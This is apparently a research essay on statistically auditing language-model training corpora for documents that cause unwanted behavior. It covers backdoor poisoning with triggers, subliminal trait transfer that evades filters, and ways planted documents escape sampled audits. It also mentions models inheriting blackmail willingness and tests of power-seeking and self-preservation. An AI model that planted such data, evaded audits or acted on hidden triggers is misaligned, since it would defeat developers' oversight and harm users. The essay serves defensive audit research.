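A random sample makes the best second detector because it can include any document and is independent of any search. Suppose the keyword search has found 60 influential documents, and a random sample then turns up 10, including 2 that the search had already found. This suggests that the search found about a fifth of the influential documents and that there are about 300 in all. However, finding 10 of those 300 through random sampling would require scoring about 33 million documents from a corpus of a billion. The estimate would also be imprecise, because with only 2 documents in common, the 95 percent interval for the total would run from about 110 to 2,400.

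## When documents act together rather than singly

The total T sums each document's contribution, measured with all the others in place. This works well if documents act more or less independently. If they don't, hundreds of documents can jointly cause a behavior while each has almost no influence, and a tail fitted to single-document scores may miss them.

### Redundancy and thresholds

Suppose a corpus contains two copies of a document, and one copy is enough to teach the model some behavior. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero. The two influences add up to zero, although removing both copies would eliminate the behavior.

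Thresholds cause a different error. Suppose the measure stays at 0 until the corpus contains 100 copies, then jumps to 1:

| Copies in the corpus | Influence of each copy | Sum of influences | Effect of removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is a hundred times too large when there are exactly 100 copies, because every copy is necessary, and zero when there are more than 100, because no single copy is necessary.

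The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added to the corpus. Each of the 250 copies then gets 1/250 of the joint effect. But calculating the exact value would require training on an impossibly large number of subsets, and a document with 1/250 of the effect would still not stand out.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

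The best evidence for a threshold in language models comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. For a given number of poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, even though the larger ones had been trained on far more clean text by then.

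The researchers got similar results when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Gleave, Pelrine and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned data.

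If the number stays near 250, the harmful fraction shrinks as the corpus grows. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up about one token in 36 million. That extrapolates to a corpus almost 60 times larger than any in the experiment. The researchers also tested only a few simple behaviors and did not check whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors.

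To see how this affects single-document influence, suppose a backdoor's strength is k⁴/(k⁴ + 150⁴), where k is the number of poisoned documents. This formula is invented, but it makes the backdoor weak at 100 documents and strong at 250, like the real ones.

| Poisoned documents | Strength of the backdoor | Sum of single-document influences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 250 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
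| 500 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The sum falls as the attack gets stronger, so the corpus with 500 poisoned documents would look the safest of the three. Deleting half of the 500 would lower the attack's strength only from 0.99 to 0.89.

Each of the 250 documents would have an influence of about 0.0016. In the running example, with a tail index of 1.28, about 22,000 documents in the corpus would have at least that much influence. A sample of 5 million would include one or two of the 250, and the auditor could not tell from their scores that they belonged to a group. Even this assumes the auditor knows the trigger. An auditor who didn't know it would measure the model's behavior on ordinary prompts, which the backdoor barely changes.

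### When the rest of the data matters

The share of poisoned documents in a dataset sometimes seems to matter more than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models to favor a target, such as Catholicism, without any trigger. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was about as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40 percent poisoned.

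A discussion under *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* offers a plausible explanation. Clean examples show the model behaving normally on ordinary prompts, which counteracts a trait meant to appear on those prompts. They don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't teach the model how to respond to it.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists from prompts without that name to the training data, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

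Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. In datasets of 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all of them were. The researchers found similar patterns with old-fashioned bird names, examples of cheating on tests, and an image classifier. However, a different model learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone.

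Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on ridge regression, which fits data while penalizing large weights. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so these examples alone can't determine which one predicts the trait. If the task is the stronger signal, the penalty favors putting weight on the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they shift the weight to the trigger.

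Here is a small example of how that works. Let the task have a signal strength of 3 and the trigger a strength of 1, and choose the two weights to minimize

Σ(prediction − trait)² + 10·(w_task² + w_trigger²)

where the trait is 1 for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones. With 100 poisoned examples alone, the trigger's weight is 0.10, so the name has little effect on an unrelated question. Adding 10 clean examples raises it to 0.50, and adding 200 raises it to 0.87. With just one poisoned example, no amount of clean data could raise it above 0.09. This agrees with the experiments, which also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

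In the German experiment, removing either all the poisoned lists or all the clean ones would lower the rate from 72 percent to zero. The two effects add up to 144 percentage points, twice the original rate. An auditor who tested the suspicious documents by training a model on them alone would find no effect. For this reason, Clarke and colleagues warn against auditing data in isolation.

### Near-duplicates hide one another

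Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how near-duplicates affect one another's influence. Their 1,500 question-and-answer records consisted of 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates, which differed by a word or part of a word. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the records. They then compared the average loss on each record between runs that included any given record and runs that didn't.

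Including a unique record in the training data lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average. For records with near-duplicates, the average reduction was only 0.50. The model had still learned these records better, though no single version was responsible. It reproduced their answers more accurately, scoring 0.36 on a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

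For a unique record, the most influential document typically had about nine times as much influence as the next. When a record had near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3. The same pattern can reveal duplicates that nobody planted. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, one image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a nearly identical image had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

These experiments probably understate the masking in a real audit. Each run left out about half of the versions, so a version was sometimes the only one present, and it then had a large effect. When an auditor removes one document from a corpus, all of its near-duplicates remain.

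### The exact influence of a set

In linear regression, an auditor can calculate exactly how far the sum of individual influences differs from the effect of removing the same data points together. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) derives a formula for the effect of removing any set of points.

Suppose the model predicts y as a slope θ times x. Least squares chooses the slope so that x·r adds up to zero over all the data, where r is a point's residual, the gap between its actual and predicted y. After the removal of a set S, the slope has to change until the same condition holds for the remaining points. The change is

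Δ(S) = (sum of x·r over the points in S) / (sum of x² over the points not in S)

The numerator is the sum of the points' contributions. The denominator measures how strongly the remaining data constrain the slope, and it shrinks as the removed set grows.

For example, suppose two identical outliers at x = 5 and y = 5 are added to data with a slope of zero and a total x² of 10. The combined slope is 50/60, or 0.83, and each outlier has a residual of 0.83 and an x·r of 4.17. Removing one outlier lowers the slope by only 4.17/35, or 0.12, because the other still raises it. Removing both lowers it by 8.33/10, or 0.83. The individual effects add up to 0.24, less than a third of the joint effect. Influence functions underestimate the joint effect even more, giving a total of 0.14, because they keep the original denominator of 60.

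### Is the set's influence more than chance?

In any dataset, some set of points has to be the most influential. Konrad and Kuschnig find that the influence this set would have by chance depends on how its size changes as the dataset grows.

If the set has a fixed size and the data have power-law tails, the largest influence follows a Fréchet distribution, the heavy-tailed limit for single values. A few extreme points can then dominate the set however large the dataset gets. The distribution's tail index, α, is the smaller of the indices for x and for the residuals. Konrad and Kuschnig write this index as ξ, which elsewhere usually means 1/α. Their instructions for running the test use the larger index, which seems to be a slip. Their simulations combined a normal distribution with one whose tail index is 5, so the smaller index would make 1/α equal 0.2 and the larger would make it zero.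 Even with only 100 observations, the estimates averaged 0.14 or 0.17, depending on which variable had the heavy tail, which is closer to 0.2 than to zero.

If the set is a fixed percentage of the data, the limit is a Gumbel distribution, which has a much lighter tail. A sum over thousands of points is close to normal as long as x·r has finite variance, so no single point matters much.

The test has four steps:

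1. Estimate the tail indices of x and the residuals, and choose the Fréchet or Gumbel distribution.
2. Set the suspicious points aside and divide the remaining data into blocks.
3. Find the most influential set in each block and fit the chosen distribution to these maxima. In the Gumbel case, adjust for the blocks being smaller than the full dataset.
4. Calculate the probability that chance alone would produce an influence as large as the suspicious set's.

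Konrad and Kuschnig applied it to a disputed finding that rugged terrain, which generally hinders economic development, benefits African countries. Removing the Seychelles changes the estimated effect by 0.077. The fitted Gumbel distribution has a location of 0.020 and a scale of 0.004, so the Seychelles' influence is about 14 scale units above the location. The probability of that by chance is

1 − exp(−e^(−14.25)) ≈ 0.0000007

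The paper's table gives an even smaller probability, which doesn't follow from the rounded parameters. Chance is a very poor explanation with either figure.

Removing Lesotho along with the Seychelles changes the estimate by only 0.046, because Lesotho shifts it in the opposite direction. The probability for the pair is an unremarkable 0.216. Testing a set can therefore hide an extreme member. In data on crime in US communities, two pairs of points each had excessive influence, but they canceled each other out, so the four points together did not.

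A set's influence can also be large without being excessive. In a dataset of 32,561 incomes, the most influential 1 percent of records could raise the estimated effect of being male from 0.062 to 0.099 or lower it to 0.021, and neither shift was unusual enough for the test to flag. A clean test result is therefore of limited value in a safety audit, because an ordinary amount of influence could be enough to make a model dangerous, and the developer would still need to know about it.

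### What doesn't carry over to language models

The exact formula requires a linear model. Removing documents from a language model's corpus can change what the model learns from all the others, so no fixed list of contributions adds up to the numerator. The theory also assumes that x and the residuals are independent, which is doubtful even in regression because extreme points tend to pull the fitted line toward themselves, making their own residuals smaller.

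Finding the most influential set is also difficult because a corpus of a billion documents contains about 10^1757 possible sets of 250. Konrad and Kuschnig use a greedy search, which builds up a set one point at a time. This is reasonable in regression, where each point contributes separately to the numerator. With a sharp threshold, every document looks equally unimportant until the search has removed enough of them to cross it, so a greedy search would have no basis for choosing which document to remove next.

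Finally, Konrad and Kuschnig have the whole dataset. But an auditor with a sample of 1 in 200 would have only one or two documents from a set of 250, and could not reconstruct the set by searching the sample.

If documents' effects are close to additive, then, as in the theory, a small set's influence probably depends mostly on its most influential document, and the tail index for single documents probably describes small sets too. The tail fit is therefore most trustworthy for behaviors that a few separate documents could cause, and least trustworthy for redundant or threshold effects.

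### Traits that no document shows

Even an auditor who had the whole set of documents from Phantom Transfer would have little hope of recognizing it, unlike the sets described so far. Draganov and colleagues told a model to admire a target and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They discarded every answer in which keyword patterns or a language model detected a reference to the target. The remaining answers looked ordinary, such as a definition of an API.

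GPT-4.1 still picked up the preference when fine-tuned on such answers from a different model. Asked for its favorite religion, leader or country, it named the target in 33 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never did. None of the four main filters flagged more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, about as often as they flagged clean ones. One of the filters was a language model that had been given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked. After it removed everything it flagged, GPT-4.1 still named the target in 22 to 66 percent of its answers. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the rate further, to between 8 and 60 percent.

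Documents that openly express a preference can also have less influence than their content suggests. When the researchers adjusted a model's internal activations to make it express the preference openly, and left its outputs unfiltered, the preference usually transferred less well.

Each example in such a dataset probably has a tiny influence. Suppose 52,000 examples raise the probability of naming the target from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. Log-probability then rises by 6.2, or about 0.00012 per example, which is well below the threshold of 0.0005 in the running example. None of these documents would enter the tail fit. But if the trait needs a substantial share of the data, a random sample will contain plenty of them. The auditor then has to recognize them, and a larger sample wouldn't help much with that.

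Averages might. If single scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.001, nobody could pick out an influence of 0.00012. But the average of 2,000 scores from the same source would have a standard error of about 0.00002, so the source would stand out clearly. (These numbers are invented, and the method works only if the auditor knows where the documents came from.)

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the Phantom Transfer data to test ways of tracing a subtle signal spread across a dataset. They report that their method, GradDiff, can identify the poisoned trait without being told what to look for. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the work, GradDiff's labels for the four targets were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history.

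According to the same summary, another of the team's methods chose 1 percent of the poisoned documents to replace with clean versions, and the rate of naming the target fell from 63 to 31 percent. Replacing a random 1 percent lowered it only to 61 percent. If these second-hand figures are right, some documents can have far more influence than others even when they all look harmless. But the experiment had a clean version of every poisoned document, which an auditor of a real corpus would not have.

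Traits also spread through data that nobody meant to poison. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that was trained on another model's responses and had inherited traits such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Having a different model write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed these two traits, but dropping those prompts altogether did not. Influence as defined here compares a corpus with and without a document, so it could be close to zero even for documents that are worth replacing. In a smaller experiment, koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, found that a habit of rationalizing could spread even through dilemmas in which no answer broke a rule.

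Transfer is far from certain, though. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models for financial reasoning on the outputs of a heavily censored Chinese model and found no sign that the new models had become more censored. This was a company's study of its own models, but its setting was closer to ordinary commercial practice than that of most of these experiments.

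The hardest behavior to audit may be one that has no source document. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) describes training models on lists of uniformly random numbers and changing a model's stated favorite animal by choosing which numbers it didn't learn from. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between runs that differed only in random seed and data order. If a number pushes one run toward elephants and another away from them, its influence averaged over runs could be near zero, even though it affected the model being audited.

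### Clustering before fitting the tail

An auditor can address some of these problems by auditing groups of documents instead of single ones. The auditor first groups near-duplicates across the whole corpus, which needs only text comparison. The auditor then samples groups and measures each one's influence by briefly training the model with and without the entire group. Adding up the members' individual scores isn't enough, as the two outliers in the regression example show.

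Scoring near-duplicates as a group fixes the masking among them, and it can reveal a heavy tail that single-document scores hide. Suppose every copy of every text adds 0.001 to the behavior measure, and the number of copies per text follows a power law with an index of 1.1. Every document then has the same influence, so single-document scores show no tail. But when the scores are added up for each text, the totals have a tail index of 1.1, and a few widely copied texts could account for much of the total influence.

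Grouping also makes large sets easier to find, because one sampled member is enough to lead the auditor to the rest if they share recognizable text. But large groups will be overrepresented, so the auditor must again divide each group's influence by its chance of selection.

The tail index depends on how the auditor groups documents. If the influence of single documents has an index of 2.5 but the number of documents per website has an index of 1.2, the total influence of websites will also have an index of about 1.2. Both figures are correct for their own units. A sensible choice is to group documents by what one person could control or a developer could remove, such as a website or a contractor's batch of examples.

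Text-based clustering doesn't help when documents work together without resembling one another. Draganov and colleagues clustered examples by their text embeddings as a defense, and the trained model still named the target in 30 to 64 percent of its answers, compared with 36 to 78 percent after random deletion. Grouping by source could work better in that experiment, because one model wrote all the poisoned examples. It wouldn't reveal an effect that needs two groups at once, such as the poisoned and clean number lists, unless the auditor tested them together, and 10,000 groups form about 50 million pairs, far too many to test by training.

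A group's total can also hide influential documents, because large opposing influences within a website can cancel out. It is therefore worth fitting the tail of the influence distribution twice, once to documents and once to groups, and investigating any group whose total is much larger or smaller than its members' scores suggest.

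## What an audit can certify when the tail's shape is unknown

Every estimate of unseen influence so far assumes that unscored documents follow the same pattern as scored ones. An auditor who doesn't assume this can still learn something from a random sample, but much less.

### One unseen document can defeat any upper limit

Suppose an auditor scores 5 million random documents from a corpus of a billion. No method can turn those scores into an upper limit on the corpus's total positive influence, T, that is always finite and is correct 95 percent of the time whatever the corpus contains.

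To see why, take any corpus and work out the limit the method would give for every possible sample. The number of possible samples is finite, so these limits have a maximum, L. Now replace one document with another whose influence is L + 1. The new total is above L, but 99.5 percent of samples don't include the new document, and for those the method gives the same limits as before, which are all too low. On the new corpus, the method is therefore right at most 0.5 percent of the time.

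Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a general version of this for random draws from an unknown distribution. Mixing a tiny probability of an enormous value into any distribution can change its mean by any amount, while most samples look the same. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, point out that the result holds even if every distribution under consideration has finite moments of all orders, so it doesn't help to assume that the tail is light without specifying how light.

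The usual margins of error for an average become accurate for any one distribution with finite variance if the sample is large enough, but how large it has to be depends on the distribution, which the auditor doesn't know. Romano and Wolf give an example that can easily be adapted to an audit. If 21 documents in the corpus have an influence of 1 and all the others have none, about 90 percent of samples would contain only zeros. The usual 95 percent interval would then run from zero to zero, and so would the bootstrap interval, because the bootstrap would have only zeros to resample. The true total is 21, so both intervals would be wrong at least 90 percent of the time.

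A lower limit is still possible, as with the betting method for financial audits, because positive influence can't fall below zero. To test whether the average influence per document could be as low as m, the auditor can calculate

p = the smallest value, for t between 0 and 1, of Π 1/(1 + t·(x/m − 1))

where the product covers every influence x in the sample. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, proved that this is a valid p-value for any sample size and any nonnegative data. Suppose one sampled document has an influence of 1 and the rest have none. Scaling up the sample gives an estimated total of 200, and the formula gives a 95 percent lower limit of about 3.7. With ten such documents, the estimate would be 2,000 and the lower limit about 820.

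Signed influence has no minimum value, so an audit cannot certify even a lower limit on its mean. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this two-sided version of the theorem, in which no finite interval for the mean is valid for every distribution.

### Assumptions that restore an upper limit

An auditor can use a random sample to bound how many documents in the corpus are more influential than the most influential one sampled. By the same counting argument as the rule of three, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that there are fewer than about 600, whatever the shape of the tail. The sample doesn't bound how influential those documents are, so any limit on their influence has to come from an assumption.

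The simplest assumption is a cap on the influence of any one document. With a cap of 0.1, unseen documents with more influence than any in the sample could add at most about 60 to the total. The estimated tail influence in the running example is 229 at a tail index of 1.28. With a cap of 1, those documents could add 600, and the cap derived from the response's log-probability is usually far higher. Only a cap as low as 0.1 would help much, and the auditor would need a reason to believe it beyond the absence of larger values in the sample.

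The auditor also needs a method designed for capped data. Romano and Wolf constructed an interval that is valid at any sample size when the data lie between known limits. As the sample grows, it becomes as narrow as the usual interval. An older method by Anderson is also valid but much less precise here. It draws a band around the observed distribution, wide enough to contain the true one 95 percent of the time, and finds the highest mean that fits inside the band. For 5 million documents, the band would allow about 600,000 documents at the cap, a thousand times as many as the simple counting argument allows.

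A limit on the variance or a higher moment can also work. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs valid confidence intervals for data with no upper limit by limiting its moments. But in a finite corpus, a numerical limit on a moment also caps each document's influence. If the average squared influence over a billion documents is at most one billionth, the squares add up to at most 1, so no document can have an influence above 1. An auditor who can't justify a cap probably can't justify the moment limit either.

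A tail model instead makes very large influences improbable. In the running example, the chance that the corpus contains a document with an influence above 20 is about 1 in 46,000 if the tail index is 2.1, but 12 percent if the index is 1.28. The auditor can use these probabilities to calculate an interval for the total. The interval allows for random error in the estimated index, but not for the possibility that the tail changes shape beyond the sample.

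The remaining option is a trusted proxy. Suppose a filter flags 10 million documents and comes with a guarantee that none of the other 990 million has an influence above 0.001. The auditor could score all the flagged documents, which are 1 percent of the corpus, and a random sample of 5 million from the rest. Unflagged documents more influential than any in the sample could then together add at most about 0.6 to the total.

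Such a guarantee would be very useful, but sampling the unflagged documents can't establish it, because a clean sample of 5 million would still be consistent with almost 600 exceptions of any size. Both the guarantee and a cap would have to come from understanding how the proxy works and how training uses each document.

### The chance that the next document is of an unseen kind

An auditor can also ask how much of the corpus consists of kinds of document that the sample doesn't contain. Capture-recapture estimates what was missed from the overlap between two searches, but the Good–Turing estimate needs only one random sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

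chance that the next item is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of items sampled

Suppose an auditor sorts 20 influential documents by subject (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of document | Number in sample |
|---|---|
| Stories about computers that fear being switched off | 7 |
| Forum arguments about machine consciousness | 5 |
| News about AI | 3 |
| Philosophy essays | 2 |
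| A survival story | 1 |
| A hospice memoir | 1 |
| A game manual | 1 |

Three kinds appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next influential document is of a new kind is 3/20, or 15 percent. This estimate comes from treating each of the 20 documents in turn as the "next" one and checking whether its kind appears among the other 19. The 17 documents in the first four rows each share a kind with at least one other document, so only the remaining three count as new.

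The estimate depends on how the auditor defines a kind of document. It would be 100 percent if every document counted as its own kind, and zero if the only kinds were fiction and nonfiction. The auditor should define the kinds before looking at the sample.

### When Good–Turing works

The estimate works well when the frequencies of the kinds follow a power law, with the jth most common kind having a frequency proportional to j^(−1/a) for some a between 0 and 1. This frequency index, a, has nothing to do with the tail index of influence. A larger a means more rare kinds. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, show that an auditor can estimate a from the share of observed kinds that appear exactly once. In the example this is 3 out of 7, or 0.43. Their formula then predicts how many new kinds would turn up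 if the auditor doubled the sample:

(2^a − 1)/a × (number of kinds seen once) = 0.81 × 3 ≈ 2.4

Precision improves slowly, though. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) shows that the relative error of Good–Turing shrinks as n^(−a/2) under a power law, and that no other estimator converges faster. If a were 0.5, halving the error would take 16 times as many documents.

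A heavy tail makes influence much harder to estimate, but it helps here. When frequencies have a heavy tail, many kinds are rare, so the sample always contains plenty that appear once, which Good–Turing uses as evidence. When frequencies fall off quickly, very few kinds appear once and the estimate becomes erratic.

A better formula can't fully solve this, because no estimator of the missing mass has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every distribution. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. Their proof uses kinds that come in pairs, with each pair half as common as the one before. One kind in each pair has three quarters of the pair's frequency and the other has one quarter, but the observer doesn't know which is which.

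Suppose the sample contains every kind up to the first member of some pair, and nothing rarer. The unseen kinds are the second member of that pair and all the later pairs. The later pairs together are exactly as common as this pair, so the unseen share is either 1.75 or 1.25 times the pair's frequency. The sample can be identical in the two cases, so an estimator has to give the same answer in both and will be wrong by at least a sixth in one of them. This can happen again with a later pair at a much larger sample size.

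The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that large errors are common. Mossel and Ohannessian proved only that errors above 0.01 percent occur more than 0.01 percent of the time, and they say they made no serious attempt to improve those numbers. They also show that an observer can estimate the unseen share accurately after learning that the frequencies are exactly geometric, meaning that each kind is rarer than the last by a constant factor. An assumption about the distribution can make this problem solvable, as it can for influence.

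The impossibility result also applies to the chance that the next value will exceed every value in the sample. An audit's upper limit of 600 documents more influential than any in the sample is still valid, but no method can reliably estimate whether the true number is 20 or 200 without assuming something about the tail.

### A precedent in software testing

Software testers already use Good–Turing to interpret tests that find no bugs. A fuzzer is a program that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Even if it finds none in a week, the software could still contain some. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, where each input is an animal and each distinct program behavior, such as a path through the code, is a species. The share of inputs whose behavior appeared only once estimates the chance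 that the next input will reveal a new behavior. If the fuzzer has found no vulnerability and can detect one when it occurs, this share is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a vulnerability.

Böhme tested the estimates on six security-critical programs, using 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. Their bias was reasonably low and shrank as testing continued, even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on what earlier ones had revealed. This is mildly encouraging for auditors who search adaptively, but a plain random sample is still safer.

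Software can still have many bugs when the discovery probability is low. In Böhme's example, a client wants the next input to have less than a 1 in 100 million chance of exposing a vulnerability. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day at the time, so at that limit, a day's inputs could still include 100,000 that expose a vulnerability. An attacker also wouldn't choose inputs at random.

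The probability also doesn't measure how serious an undiscovered bug would be, and the same limitation applies to documents. In the running example, suppose 25 of the 500 exceedances belong to kinds seen only once. Good–Turing then estimates that 5 percent of the roughly 100,000 influential documents in the corpus, or 5,000, are of unseen kinds. At a tail index of 1.28, their total influence would be about 11 if they resemble the other exceedances. If each were as influential as the most influential document in a typical sample (0.064), the total would be 320, and some could be more influential still.

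### Planted documents need not follow the tail

Extrapolating from moderately influential documents to very influential ones makes sense if similar processes produced both. But an attacker can choose how many documents to plant and how influential to make them, and doesn't have to plant any moderately influential ones that the auditor could take as a warning.

Suppose the ordinary documents in the running example have a tail index of 2.1, so their tail influence is about 95. An attacker adds 250 documents with an influence of 0.5 each, which raises the total by 125. About 29 percent of samples would contain none of the attacker's documents. In those samples the fit would look excellent, but the auditor's estimate would be less than half the true tail influence.

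If the sample did contain the planted document, the Hill estimate would fall only from 2.10 to about 2.05, so the auditor would have to notice the document itself. Under the fitted tail, a document that influential should appear in only about one in 4,000 audits, so it would be an obvious outlier. But if the ordinary documents had an index of 1.1, more than a fifth of samples would contain an ordinary document that influential, and the planted one wouldn't stand out. The auditor should therefore read the most influential documents, not just fit a curve to them. Even this won't expose planted documents that work as a group, like the 250 in the backdoor experiments, because each one may have very little influence.

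The counting argument holds however cleverly an attacker chooses the planted documents, because it depends only on the random draw. It requires that the developer fix the corpus before the auditor draws the sample, and that nobody can predict which documents the auditor will pick. The argument applies to influence scores rather than true influence, so it would fail if the attacker could write influential documents that score low.

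An auditor who knows where an attacker could have written can set a much tighter limit. Suppose only 20 million documents come from sources that outsiders can edit, and the auditor draws the entire sample of 5 million from those. Each planted document then has a 1 in 4 chance of being in the sample, and a clean sample would rule out 11 or more planted documents at 95 percent confidence, instead of 600 or more. I think checking where documents came from is a better use of effort than refining the tail fit, although it misses documents planted in any source that the developer wrongly considers secure.

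### Auditing outputs directly

An auditor could skip the corpus and measure how often the model misbehaves. This avoids the Bahadur–Savage problem because each output either shows the behavior or doesn't, so it scores 0 or 1 and the rule of three applies. If none of 3 million outputs to randomly chosen user queries is harmful, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful outputs is below about 1 in a million, without assuming anything about a tail.

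But at that rate, a model that answers a billion queries a day could still produce up to 1,000 harmful outputs daily. Two recent methods are designed to measure much rarer behavior without sampling billions of outputs.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from the probability that a given query produces the behavior. This probability can be tiny but measurable even if the model refuses every time in an ordinary test. The researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

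They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one response:

1 − Π(1 − p), where p is each query's probability and the product covers all the queries

The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of getting at least one is 63 percent. In tests on up to 500,000 queries, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20 when made from 1,000 queries, compared with about 300 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores.

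The method did better on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and a model copying itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, which tells a model what role to play, and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice. Its forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal. But multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do in practice.

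*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* addresses an earlier step, which is measuring the probability for a single query. Its researchers make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, sample responses from that version, and weight each harmful response by how likely the original model would be to give it:

estimated probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under original model / probability under unsafe version]

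If half of the unsafe version's responses were harmful, and each was 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the original model's estimated rate of harmful responses would be 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples, the unsafe version would produce about 250 harmful responses, while the original model would probably produce none.

In tests on 313 harmful requests and five models with published weights, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Ordinary testing had made the models look much safer than they were. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when it gave 10,000 responses per request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent. For OLMo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

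The estimated probability of a harmful response from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand when another model rephrased a request without changing its meaning. A forecast's accuracy therefore depends on the auditor's sample of queries. Both methods assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful when users adapt to the model and look for weaknesses. The importance-sampling method also needs access to the model's weights, relies on another model to judge harm, and has been tested only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

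Output audits measure the documents' combined effect, so redundancy and thresholds don't cause the problems they cause in a data audit. Output audits also work when the training corpus is secret. But they don't identify the documents responsible or predict whether removing some of them would help, and they provide little evidence about the next model trained on the same text. They will usually miss a backdoor unless the test queries include its trigger.

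A data audit can investigate what causes a behavior, and an auditor reading influential or suspiciously similar documents might find a trigger that nobody would think to test. The audit can't determine how often users will encounter the behavior. If possible, an auditor should also test the model's outputs, and do so first to learn which behaviors are worth tracing. OLMo 3 7B would be a good model to try this on because its training corpus is public.

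### What a defensible audit report states

An audit report should make clear which conclusions come from the random draw and which depend on the tail model. The table shows what such a report could contain for the running example, with a tail index of 1.28. The table's entries are invented or calculated from invented numbers.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Behavior measure | Log-probability of one fixed refusal to be shut down, for one named model, with results for five paraphrases |
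| Sampling frame | 1 billion documents, fixed before the draw; 5 million sampled uniformly; a further 30 million licensed documents unavailable |
| Threshold sensitivity | Tail index of 1.35 with 50 exceedances, 1.28 with 500 and 1.22 with 5,000 |
| Interval for the tail index | 1.17 to 1.39 with 500 exceedances |
| Assumed cap | 4.0; unseen-size share of 19 percent with the cap and 26 percent without it |
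| Checks by retraining | 40 of the 500 exceedances tested by brief further training, with and without each document; a smaller model retrained without all 500 |

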